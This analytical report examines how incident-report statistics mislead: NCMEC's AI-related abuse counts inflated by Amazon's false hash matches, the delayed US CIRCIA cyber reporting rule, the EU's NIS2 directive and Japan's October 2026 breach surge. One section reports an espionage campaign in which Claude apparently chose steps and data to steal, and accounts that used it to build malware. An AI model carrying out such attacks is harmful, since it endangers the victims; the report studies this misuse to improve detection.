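*AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), a July 2025 New York Times story as reprinted by The Star, reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 2025 reports and OpenAI 75,000. Stability AI, which runs the image generator Stable Diffusion, had sent fewer than 30. A reader could easily have concluded that Amazon's AI products were producing abuse images on a huge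 scale.

The New York Times corrected the story the next day, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The correction said that the figure also included attempts to create such material, but this was still wrong about most of the reports. Later that year, NCMEC wrote of an "alarming increase" and, as Pfefferkorn points out, did not explain that a checked box could mean several things.

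The figure reached the Senate within two weeks. *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), published by Senator Cornyn's office on 22 July, cited "nearly half a million incidents" as evidence that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate". The bill would encourage AI developers to screen their training data for known abuse images and report what they find. Amazon was already doing this, and its screening had produced most of the half million. If the bill had worked as intended, it would probably have increased the count that its sponsors cited as evidence of the problem.

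Even the total was uncertain. In a March letter, Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, cites NCMEC testimony that there were 440,419 reports in the first half of 2025. That is less than the 455,000 that Amazon and OpenAI supposedly sent between them, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or count something different. Grassley uses the number as evidence that AI cases were "skyrocketing", although Bloomberg had already explained where most of the reports came from, in an article the letter cites on the next page.

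### What Amazon had been reporting

Bloomberg's investigation appeared on 29 January 2026, and The Star reprinted it as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. Before training its AI models, the company compared data collected from outside sources with a database of known abuse images, removed the matches and reported them.

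The comparison uses hashing, which turns a file into a short code. Some hashing systems give similar codes to similar pictures, so a resized copy still matches the original. The operator chooses how similar two codes must be to count as a match. Amazon set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything and told Bloomberg that this produced a high percentage of false matches.

It took a human review to show how high. In an April 2026 letter to Grassley, Amazon (2026) reported these results for the whole of 2025:

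| Amazon's reports from scanning training data | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed with NCMEC | 1,098,047 |
| Confirmed as abuse material after human review | 4,376 |
| False matches, retracted | 1,093,671 |

The false matches made up 99.60% of the reports. The software could have produced that result without being especially inaccurate, because genuine matches were so rare. Amazon has said publicly that it scanned "billions" of items. If that means two billion, the software wrongly flagged about one item in 1,800, while genuine matches turned up about once in 460,000 items.

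A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because the company loses very little by wrongly discarding a million items out of billions. It makes much less sense for sending reports to an organisation that has to look for children in danger. Amazon used the same matches for both, and until 2026 it reported them without human review.

Amazon's reports also increased after the newspaper story. Pfefferkorn counts 30,759 reports in all of 2024, or 84 a day, from Amazon AI Services, the account Amazon used for this scanning. In the first half of 2025, the account sent about 2,100 a day. Subtracting the first-half figure from the 2025 total leaves about 718,000 for the second half, or 3,900 a day.

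Amazon defended the reports as a precaution and said it lacked the details that would have made them useful because the data came from outside sources. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that NCMEC could do nothing with the reports. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, a representative of Amazon AI Services told NCMEC that the company had intentionally designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user.

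That explanation is only partly convincing. After the review, Amazon gave NCMEC web addresses for confirmed material where it could, so some of the missing detail was recoverable. Amazon also knew from the start that it was scanning training data, and it could have said so in every report without knowing where a particular image came from.

### What remains without Amazon

NCMEC published its first breakdown of the 2025 total in March 2026. The figures in the table are minimums, rounded to the nearest thousand or more.

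| NCMEC's category | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no usable detail | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a typed request | 30,000 |
| Users using AI on an abuse file without a typed request | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
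| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |

Excluding Amazon, these categories add up to 330,000. A later version of NCMEC's web page *Generative AI (GAI)* gives a total of more than 400,000 for the year. It raises the unclear group from 133,000 to more than 200,000 and leaves the other categories unchanged. Most likely, the first breakdown left out about 70,000 reports, since 1.5 million minus 1.1 million is 400,000, not 330,000, and NCMEC has now added them to the unclear group.

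About half of the remaining reports therefore show only that AI was involved somehow. Another 12,000 concern training data, which reflects what is on the internet rather than what people do with AI.

The largest group of known uses, the 145,000 reports involving AI tools and abuse files but no typed request, is also hard to interpret. In March, NCMEC said these users altered or manipulated the files. Its later page says they used AI to "engage or alter" them, which could include a user who uploaded an illegal image to a chatbot and got nothing back. NCMEC's annual report counts this whole group among its 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made abuse material. Without the group, that figure would be 37,000.

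The restated figure of 400,000 is about six times the 67,000 reports in 2024. But Amazon was also reporting in 2024. If NCMEC counted all 30,759 reports from Amazon AI Services as AI-related, about 36,000 came from everyone else, and the rise without Amazon is elevenfold. Removing the unclear reports and the training data from the 2025 figure leaves 185,000, less than three times the 2024 total. That comparison understates the rise, because the 2024 total surely included unclear reports too, and they can't be removed because NCMEC has not published a breakdown for that year.

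So the number of AI-related reports from other companies almost certainly rose, though the size of the increase is very uncertain from the published figures. Bloomberg's story had left a different impression. McNulty had said that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn took this as good news about how little AI-generated material companies were reporting. Two months later, NCMEC published a non-Amazon total in the hundreds of thousands. McNulty may have meant only reports about training data, though 12,000 of those isn't a small number either.

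A rise in reports could still come mostly from a few companies. If the first-half total of 485,000 is right, companies other than Amazon filed about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 and about 295,000 in the second. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, filed 135,000 reports in 2025. OpenAI filed 75,000 of the first-half reports, so at most 30,000 of them can be xAI's. If NCMEC counted all of xAI's reports as AI-related, then at least 105,000 of them arrived in the second half, more than a third of the non-Amazon total for that period. According to the Senate committee's summary, xAI also resubmitted all its past reports with better user information, so some may be counted twice.

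Files that people have examined give a better idea of the trend. NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. NCMEC had found more than 20,000 such files in the first half of 2024. If it counted both in the same way, at most 138,000 belong to the next eighteen months, or 46,000 per half-year. That is a little over twice the rate of early 2024, a much smaller rise than in the reports. The count depends on how many files staff had time to examine and how well they could recognise increasingly convincing fakes.

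The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit whose analysts assess abuse imagery themselves, provides a check from outside the US reporting system. It identified two AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025, according to the New York Times story. Over the whole of 2024 and 2025 it assessed 15,036 AI-generated images and videos, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. These numbers are small and depend on where the analysts look, but changes in labelling can't easily explain a jump from two videos to more than a thousand. The jump also fits with the improvement in video generators over that year.

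These counts all miss people who run a downloaded model on their own computer. NCMEC's policy note explains that anyone can modify an open-source model and use it without contacting a company's server. No service can detect the request or the result unless the user later uploads the file somewhere that scans for it. CyberTipline reports may therefore grow fastest where AI companies monitor use, even if the worst misuse happens elsewhere.

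The total number of reports is also a questionable denominator for the AI share. AI-related reports were about 0.3% of all reports in 2024 and, excluding Amazon's, about 2% in 2025. The total includes more than 3.6 million reports from TikTok, which NCMEC told the Senate committee routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation. TikTok has since cut back on such reports, which will raise the AI share slightly even if people's use of AI doesn't change.

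### Whether to blame the form or the companies

Pfefferkorn argues that NCMEC controls the design of its form and knew by February 2025, when the Stanford team interviewed its staff, that companies ticked the "Generative AI" box for different reasons. The same box covered known images found in training data and newly generated images, so nobody could tell which a report concerned unless the company added an explanation. Pfefferkorn also blames Amazon for sending hundreds of thousands of unusable reports, and asks why neither organisation cleared up the confusion sooner.

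The day after Bloomberg's story, NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year modernisation that would allow more detailed reports. It added that companies decide almost entirely what to enter, so the quality of reports depends on their answers even when the form is well designed. Amazon had not even included the file or its hash. NCMEC had learned of the false matches only the week before.

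The law supports NCMEC's point, since it leaves the contents of a report to the provider. NCMEC wants Congress to give companies incentives to include more. Even so, a better form would probably have helped in this case. Amazon's million reports came from a single automated process, so one engineer could have labelled them all correctly by choosing "found in training data" from a menu once. A company that leaves a free-text box empty might well use a menu, since it would take only a minute to set up.

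NCMEC's own numbers suggest that the checkbox was not the only problem. Pfefferkorn and Techdirt both describe Amazon as ticking the box on its reports. Yet NCMEC says that companies marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated in the three years to December 2025, and Amazon sent about a hundred times that many reports in one of those years. Amazon's reports contained no files, so there may have been nothing to mark. NCMEC perhaps counted them as AI-related for another reason, such as the name of the account. If so, better checkboxes would not have been enough, because the rule for adding a report to the AI total was also too broad.

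Comparing the 11,000 files that companies marked with the 158,000 that NCMEC staff labelled also gives a rough measure of how often companies miss AI-generated material. If the larger set includes every file in the smaller one, companies marked only about 7% of the files that NCMEC recognised as AI-generated. The true share is lower still, because companies and staff will both have missed some AI-generated files.

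Companies failed to mark most AI-generated files, while more than a million reports were counted in the AI total for reasons unrelated to AI misuse. The FBI's keyword count of AI-related complaints can also include false positives, but no single complainant can distort it on that scale.

Newspapers reported NCMEC's first-half total within two weeks of the end of June, whereas FinCEN usually takes most of a year to publish its figures. But Bloomberg did not explain the number until more than six months later, and Amazon's human review came later still. An early figure that takes this long to correct can do more harm than a late one, especially when legislators are already citing it.

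### What has changed in 2026

The clearest changes so far are in how companies fill in their reports. In August 2026, NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies under investigation had improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people check matches from public web data before reporting them, and it includes the source addresses, file names and files. xAI has begun to include the user's prompt, where there is one, in reports about generated images, which should help NCMEC distinguish attempts to generate an image from uploads.

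NCMEC now separates its annual AI figure into the categories in the table, but it does not appear to have announced a replacement for the single AI option on the form. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC for the AI-related reports it had made available to US police, broken down into enticement, abuse material and trafficking. A matching breakdown for the years before 2025 would best show how large the real rise was.

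The 2026 total will be hard to compare with 2025's. Amazon's human review should remove about a million reports. xAI had already filed more than 127,000 in 2026 when it answered the senators, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*, published in June. At that pace, xAI would at least double its 2025 figure, which could mean that more users are breaking the rules, that xAI is catching more of them, or both. NCMEC's annual report for 2025 still gives 1.5 million AI-related reports, while its web page on AI gives more than 400,000. If the 2026 total is 600,000, a journalist could correctly report a fall of 60% or a rise of 50%, depending on which 2025 figure they used.

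## Cyber incident reports from critical infrastructure

A hospital or power company that is hacked usually has more technical evidence than a fraud victim, such as server logs, copies of the malicious software and a list of the accounts the intruder used. Its staff can often work out what the intruder did hour by hour and still not know whether an AI helped.

In the United States, most critical infrastructure organisations do not yet have to report break-ins to a central authority. Congress created that duty in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), but it takes effect only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule.

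### What CIRCIA will require

Under the law, an organisation will have 72 hours to report a covered incident once it reasonably believes one occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). As with bank reports, the 72-hour deadline runs from discovery, not from the event.

The duty will apply to owners and operators in 16 sectors, according to the law firm Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026). These include chemicals, dams, banking, health care and water. CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 would cover most organisations in those sectors that are too large to count as small businesses, plus smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. CISA estimated the total at about 316,000. They would have to report only "substantial" incidents, such as a serious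 loss of data, a disruption of services or safety systems, or a break-in through a supplier such as a cloud provider.

The government had previously relied on companies to report incidents voluntarily. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the move to mandatory reporting to the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software and got into federal agencies and companies in many industries. The public learned of it in December 2020 because one victim, the security firm FireEye, chose to disclose its own break-in. In the Colonial Pipeline attack, ransomware led the operator to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for several days in 2021.

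SolarWinds is the better argument for collecting reports across sectors, because a regulator that oversees only banks or only power companies would have seen only a small part of it. Similarly, if someone used the same AI tool against a hospital, a bank and a water company, three regulators might each receive one odd report, and only an agency with all three could recognise the pattern.

CIRCIA also requires CISA to publish anonymised findings from the reports every quarter, but they don't have to include a figure for AI. FinCEN has no such schedule for its studies of bank reports.

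### Why the rule is late

In a January 2025 Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), CISA still expected mandatory reporting to begin in late 2025 or early 2026. By August 2025 the government had moved the final rule to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). CISA therefore missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the rule.

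CISA then planned online "town halls" for March and April 2026 to hear from each sector again. A lapse in the department's funding delayed them, according to *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*, a summary by the security company Bright Defense. After the meetings, the government set a new target of September. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino.

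The final rule does not appear to have come out by early December. A White House review normally lasts up to 90 days, which would end around 30 December, though officials can extend it. A major rule usually cannot take effect until 60 days after publication, so the first mandatory reports are unlikely before February 2027.

According to Mascellino, only federal civilian agencies must currently report incidents to CISA, which encourages everyone else to do so voluntarily. CISA's portal also accepts reports that other regulators require from companies, such as those the Transportation Security Administration requires from pipeline operators. Nobody could calculate a rate from this mix of reports. A company with its own security team and good contacts at CISA is probably much more likely than a small water utility to volunteer a report, and it is also more likely to notice that an attacker used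 AI.

### The form that CISA revised in November

On 9 November 2026 CISA released a more detailed version of its reporting form. The form now covers whether the incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider. It also describes the attacker's activity in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The catalogue's entries are called techniques, and each belongs to one or more tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data. Because the reports use the same names and numbers, CISA can compare an incident at a port with one at a hospital.

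The new form doesn't seem to include a question about the attacker's use of AI, though one could have fitted in easily. CISA's *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, a draft that apparently became the basis of the form, covers the incident type, the vulnerabilities exploited, the systems affected and the technical traces left behind, but not the attacker's use of AI.

A reporter who knows that AI was involved could still say so in the summary, in the optional description of the attacker's techniques or in a field for other information. An analyst would then have to search the text and, as with bank reports, exclude reports that mention only the victim's own AI software. The search would also return incidents in which someone stole data from the victim's chatbot.

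ATT&CK itself offers the better chance of a usable AI marker. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the main additions in the version released on 13 October. If CISA included these techniques in its form, people filing reports could select one from a menu, and CISA could count the selections without reading free text.

This may not produce a good count soon. The draft form lists 14 tactics for ordinary office networks, while the October version of ATT&CK has 15, so CISA evidently drafted the form from an older version. Unless it updated the menu before November, reporters can't select the new techniques. The draft also lets them avoid the full catalogue by picking only a broad tactic or ticking a box to state that they have no techniques to report yet. Someone filling in the form during an emergency may well do either.

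Victims also can't see some of the behaviour in the catalogue. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* entry covers attackers who put questions to public AI tools. Its example is Kimsuky, a hacking group linked to North Korea, which used language models to identify think tanks and experts to target. MITRE notes that "much of this takes place outside the visibility of the target organization". A victim could select this technique only after someone else told it what the attacker did.

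Even if companies did mark AI use in their reports, the public might not learn the total. In its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, a document federal agencies file to get approval for a form, CISA writes that the results "will not be published for statistical purposes". CISA does plan to use them for warnings, so one detailed report could quickly help other companies, but outsiders would have no published figures to check for a trend.

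The series would not last long anyway, because CISA will use a separate form for CIRCIA reports. In 2024 it proposed that those reports include the attacker's techniques, any malicious software and whatever the victim knows about who was responsible, but it proposed no item on AI. CISA may have added one to the rule now under review. If it hasn't, the largest new collection of cyber incident reports in the United States will also start without one.

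### Telling an AI intruder from a human one

A log of events on a victim's computers may show that an account signed in at 02:14, listed the files in a folder and copied forty of them. The entries look the same whether a person typed the commands, an ordinary program ran them or an AI system chose them, because the computers record the commands they receive but not how the sender decided on them.

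Attackers may also do much of their work with AI before the victim's logs record anything. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that their employer, the AI company Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each user's requests to Anthropic's Claude models by ATT&CK technique. The most common use was developing tools, mostly malware, which appeared in 69% of the accounts. Only 6.5% used the models to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. An attacker can write malware with an AI's help weeks before using it, and a victim who captures the finished program may find nothing unusual about it.

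The sample covers only Anthropic users whose activity the company knew in enough detail to classify. Attackers who run their own models may behave differently. Still, the sample provides direct evidence, unavailable to victims, of what people asked an AI to do.

A list of techniques can also miss what makes an AI-run attack different. The highest-scoring attacker in the study ran an espionage campaign in which Claude did much of the work itself, including choosing the next step and deciding which data to take. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques in that campaign, about as many as they counted for dozens of attackers they rated medium risk. Even accurate reports of those techniques from the victims would have looked ordinary. In June 2026, ATT&CK had no entry for an AI that runs a whole attack on its own. MITRE's October additions may have partly filled that gap.

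Investigators have four main kinds of evidence, and they differ a lot in strength.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Captured tools | The attacker's software was built to call on an AI model | Tools written with an AI's help may look like any others |
| Speed | No person was typing the commands | Ordinary programs are just as fast |
| Traces of prompts | Someone gave instructions to a model | The victim's own AI tools leave similar text, and an attacker can plant it |
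| The AI developer's records | What the attacker asked for and received | Nobody has such records for a model the attacker runs privately |

Speed is probably the easiest of these signs to overrate. Attackers have automated their work for decades, so a thousand actions in a minute point to software but not necessarily to AI. A stronger sign is an intruder who repeatedly meets unexpected obstacles and adapts sensibly within seconds, for hours. Investigators need detailed, well-timed logs to see this, and smaller organisations often don't keep them. A slow attack may still involve AI, because a person may be copying advice from a chatbot by hand.

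Captured tools and prompts are stronger evidence, especially if investigators find them together on a machine the attacker controlled. A prompt is an instruction to an AI model, usually in everyday language, so it can reveal both that the attacker used AI and what for. The AI company's records are the strongest evidence when they exist, but someone has to connect an account at that company with a break-in at, for example, a port. The port may not know which company to ask, and the company may not know who the victim is.

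A case in Mexico shows how much work this can take. An unknown attacker broke into several government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, and the security firm Gambit Security published its findings in April. Gambit asked Dragos, a company that specialises in industrial systems, to examine the intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the company's analysis of more than 350 artefacts (files and other traces of the attack).

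Dragos concluded that current AI models do not give attackers new abilities specific to industrial equipment, but can make that equipment easier to find for someone already inside the office network. A water company could use that conclusion to decide what to protect first. It would have learned very little from a ticked box for "AI used".

The public account came about two months after the campaign ended and four months after it began. A report written within 72 hours of discovering such an attack would probably have described stolen data and misused accounts but left out the AI. The AI mark would have to be added in an update, which CISA's form allows. In its estimates, the agency assumed that half of reporters would file an update and a quarter would file a second. If investigators usually needed until the second update to establish that an attacker had used AI, about three quarters of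 the reports would never include that finding. CISA would also have to revise its earlier totals as updates arrived.

The sensitivity of these reports may also change over time. Guru and colleagues found that in the second half of their study, attackers used AI somewhat more for work inside networks and less for building tools. An AI that operates inside the victim's network leaves more traces there than one that helped write a program beforehand. If the shift continues, victims will recognise AI more often, and the share of reports that mention AI could rise faster than attackers' use of it.

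A yes-or-no answer about AI use would stop being useful if almost every attacker used AI for something, even just to translate an email, because the answer would be yes in nearly every report. Analysts would then need to know whether the AI had advised a person, written the tools or run the attack, and most victims could not tell them.

### The European Union's earlier warning

The EU already requires reports like those CIRCIA will require. Its NIS2 directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. These organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

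The early warning must state whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The notification adds a first assessment and any available technical traces. The final report must describe the type of threat or the root cause that probably led to the incident. AI use would most naturally be mentioned there, and investigators are more likely to find evidence of it in a month than in three days. But the directive does not specifically require this, so an organisation can describe the cause as "phishing" or "stolen password" and still comply fully.

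National authorities send anonymised summaries to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, every three months. The summaries include near misses that organisations report voluntarily, which could reveal failed AI-assisted attacks. ENISA must report its findings every six months to the member states' cooperation bodies, but not to the public. The directive doesn't require a count of incidents involving AI at any of these stages.

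In its threat report for 2025, ENISA wrote that AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide. A worldwide share can't come from notifications that only organisations under EU law have to file. The figure may be right, but it doesn't show how often European victims recognised AI in the incidents they reported.

The early warning should still reach a national authority sooner than a CIRCIA report reaches CISA, by two days if both organisations wait until the deadline. Two days could matter a great deal to the companies the same attacker targets next. For an analyst measuring a trend over a year, the difference is negligible compared with the months that may pass before anyone recognises that AI was involved.

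### Objections to CIRCIA

Companies complained that the 2024 proposal covered too many organisations and too many incidents. The law firm Wiley lists the main objections in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Commenters feared that the rule would produce too many reports about low-impact incidents, thought too little had been done to fit it to existing duties, and worried about handing over sensitive information.

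The complaint about duplicate duties is understandable. In 2023, a federal council reviewed 52 existing or proposed requirements for reporting cyber incidents (Bright Defense). A utility may have to report one incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber on a panel held by Congress's audit office. Another 72-hour reporting duty, for federal contractors who handle sensitive government data, was close to final in October (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*).

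Duplicate reports also distort counts, as they did with bank reports on ransomware. FinCEN could match the bank reports within one database, but the energy regulator, the coast guard and CISA may receive reports of the same break-in with different names, dates and categories.

Officials have responded mainly by promising to harmonise the reporting systems. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into this. CIRCIA lets an organisation skip the report to CISA if it must give another agency substantially similar information in a similar time and that agency has an agreement with CISA. CISA's current portal lets an organisation filing a report name the other regulator's requirement, and CISA intends to pass such reports on to regulators with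 which it has an arrangement.

Fewer duplicate reports would help companies and analysts. But if a company can report to a different agency instead, that agency's form may have no ATT&CK menu, and CISA would then receive the report without the field most likely to indicate AI use.

The objection about minor reports is partly about staffing. CISA's estimates for its current form assume that 26,000 respondents will send 45,500 reports and updates a year, and that each will take an employee one hour. That is roughly 22 people working full time. An hour is enough to read a report and perhaps notice a link to another one, but hardly enough to examine the evidence that an attacker used AI. In September, the agency was still short of staff in important posts (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

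A narrower rule could improve the remaining reports by giving CISA's staff more time to follow them up. But it would also leave out more small and failed attacks, where a new method may appear first. If AI makes attacks cheaper, criminals may target organisations that were previously not worth the effort, many of which would be too small for the rule to cover.

Adding a question about AI would also slightly increase the burden that companies complain about. CISA received three relevant comments when it first proposed the new form in October 2024, and none in the second round. One commenter wanted fewer questions, and CISA shortened the form. Another wanted a new question about how prepared the victim had been, and CISA agreed. According to CISA's summary, nobody proposed a question about the attacker's use of AI, though a single well-argued comment might have been enough to get one added.

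The concern about sensitive information matters most while reporting is voluntary. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with the government or one another. CISA's draft form lets companies mark such signs as covered by this law. A company would use the same fields to list a captured tool or the address of an AI service that the tool contacted. CISA expects few reports to use a separate protection scheme for critical infrastructure information, since it has received fewer than ten qualifying reports a year.

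The 2015 law lapsed at the end of September 2025, and in November Congress revived it only until the end of January 2026. A year later its future was still uncertain. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators were urgently asking for a ten-year renewal, citing AI threats. Without the law's protection, a company's lawyers might advise it to report less or to leave out technical details. The number of reports that mention AI could then fall even as attackers used AI more.

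## Data breach notifications and the attacks of autumn 2026

Breach notification laws require organisations to tell a regulator, the people affected, or both when someone steals or exposes personal data they hold. Legislators wrote these laws so that people could change a password, cancel a card or watch for fraud, and statistics about attackers are a by-product. An intruder who steals designs or access keys but no personal data may not appear in those statistics.

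Data breach notification laws cover far more organisations than the rules for banks or power companies, because almost every business keeps data about its customers. The sharpest recent jump in any series of mandatory incident reports came under these laws, in Japan in October 2026.

### What a breach notice contains

Reporting duties differ greatly across the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and three sets of American rules. The American rules include HIPAA, the health privacy law, and a rule on cyber incidents that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 to protect investors.

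| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | What the notice must contain | Does it ask how the attacker got in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours, to a national regulator | Nature of the breach, rough numbers of people and records, likely consequences, countermeasures | Only as part of the "nature" of the breach |
| HIPAA | The organisation discovers the breach, or would have with reasonable diligence | 60 days, to patients | What happened, dates of the breach and its discovery, types of data, advice to patients | The government's form has a category for hacking |
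| US state laws | Usually discovery | Varies; 30 days in California | Varies; California prescribes headings such as "What Happened" | Seldom in any detail |
| SEC rule | The company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | Four business days | Nature, scope and timing of the incident, and its effect on the company | No, and the company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response |

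European regulators treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that someone has compromised personal data. The organisation does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it can send the details in stages. The first notice may therefore describe the stolen data well but include little about the break-in.

Under HIPAA, the government can learn of small breaches very late. If a breach affects at least 500 people, the hospital must tell the government when it tells the patients. If it affects fewer, the hospital can wait until 60 days after the end of the year. A clinic that discovered the theft of 400 records in January 2026 would have until 1 March 2027 to tell the government.

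Every US state has its own breach notification law, and some of these laws keep the attacker's method out of the letters to residents. Massachusetts forbids companies to describe the nature of the breach in those letters, though they must describe it to the state's attorney general. Under the SEC rule, the filing deadline depends on when the company decides that the incident is material, which it must do without unreasonable delay. Two companies hit by the same attack on the same day can therefore file weeks apart.

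None of these laws requires a company to report whether the attacker used AI. Describing the method as "unauthorised access to a web server" is usually enough.

### Japan's 830 reports in sixteen days

Japan's rules suit early warning better. A company must send the Personal Information Protection Commission a preliminary report within three to five days of discovering a breach, and a fuller one within 60 days if the cause may be an attack. It must report a suspected attack even if only one person is affected, and the form includes a field for the cause.

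In late October 2026 the commission released preliminary statistics from these reports for the first time, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The commission's table, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), counts reports of unauthorised access by the month they arrived. The daily rates are calculated from those counts.

| Month, 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Affecting over 1 million people | Number of people unknown |
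|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

From April to June the commission received 514 reports, or 5.6 a day. The October rate was about nine times as high. Counting only working days, when most offices file, gives the same increase. The October rate was also five times September's, which was already well above the spring's.

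The spring was not quiet either. The commission received 1,256 such reports, or 3.4 a day, in fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026.

The table excludes financial and telecommunications companies because they report through other authorities. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the true scale could therefore be larger. The 260 million in that headline adds up the people affected in each incident, so it counts many people more than once.

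Private-sector organisations reported 17,139 breaches of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*, so only about 7% were break-ins. If the other breaches continued at the same pace, the total rose from about 49 reports a day in the spring to about 95 in October. The total therefore nearly doubled, a much smaller increase than in break-ins alone.

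### One supplier, many reports

A single break-in at a shared supplier can produce many reports. According to the commission's notes, when a company outsources the handling of personal data, the company and its contractor may both report the same event. If the contractor serves hundreds of companies, each of them may file a report.

On 13 November attackers hit KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, and the breaches affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press story. If each company filed a report, that one attack would have led to more reports than the 2,094 the commission received between April and mid-October.

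The KARTE attack came too late to affect the October figure, but a similar attack earlier could have raised it. At September's rate, the commission would have received about 160 reports in sixteen days. To account for the whole jump, attacks on shared suppliers would have to have caused the other 670 or so.

The Jiji story also cites a survey by MM Research Institute, which found fewer than ten breaches a month at business cloud services until the summer. The number began to surge in October and reached 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. The survey seems to count providers rather than their customers, so even a few more such breaches in October could have meant hundreds more reports.

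Suppliers probably explain only part of the jump. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office described a different pattern in a document of 26 October, which the trade publication ScanNetSecurity summarised in *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). Attackers were systematically probing websites and apps across Japan, breaking into vulnerable servers, and searching their databases for personal information. Such cases had surged in October and spread beyond online shops, the usual target.

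The commission could settle the question by matching its reports to one another, as FinCEN did with ransomware. It has published only the number of reports.

### Changes in who files

Companies may also have become more likely to report. Japan's July 2026 amendments to its privacy law do not explain this, because the earliest provisions take effect on 17 January 2027, according to Watanabe's *令和8年改正個人情報保護法* (2026), a lawyer's guide to the amendments. Japan has also asked 258 infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents under a separate cyber-defence scheme. Even if each had also sent a report to the privacy commission, that would account for only 258 of the 670 extra reports.

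Publicity is a better candidate. On 6 October a cabinet minister warned the public about further harm from leaked data. The next day the commission issued an alert on large-scale leaks, *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表* (2026). On 8 October the government asked ministries to send incident information to the cybersecurity office and to alert their industries. On 9 October it warned companies to check their web systems, suppliers and data.

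After that week, companies that had put off examining their logs probably examined them, and some probably found intrusions from the summer. The commission counts those intrusions in October, when it received the reports. Companies may also have filed sooner, before they knew much. In October, 24% of reports omitted the number of people affected, compared with 6% in the spring.

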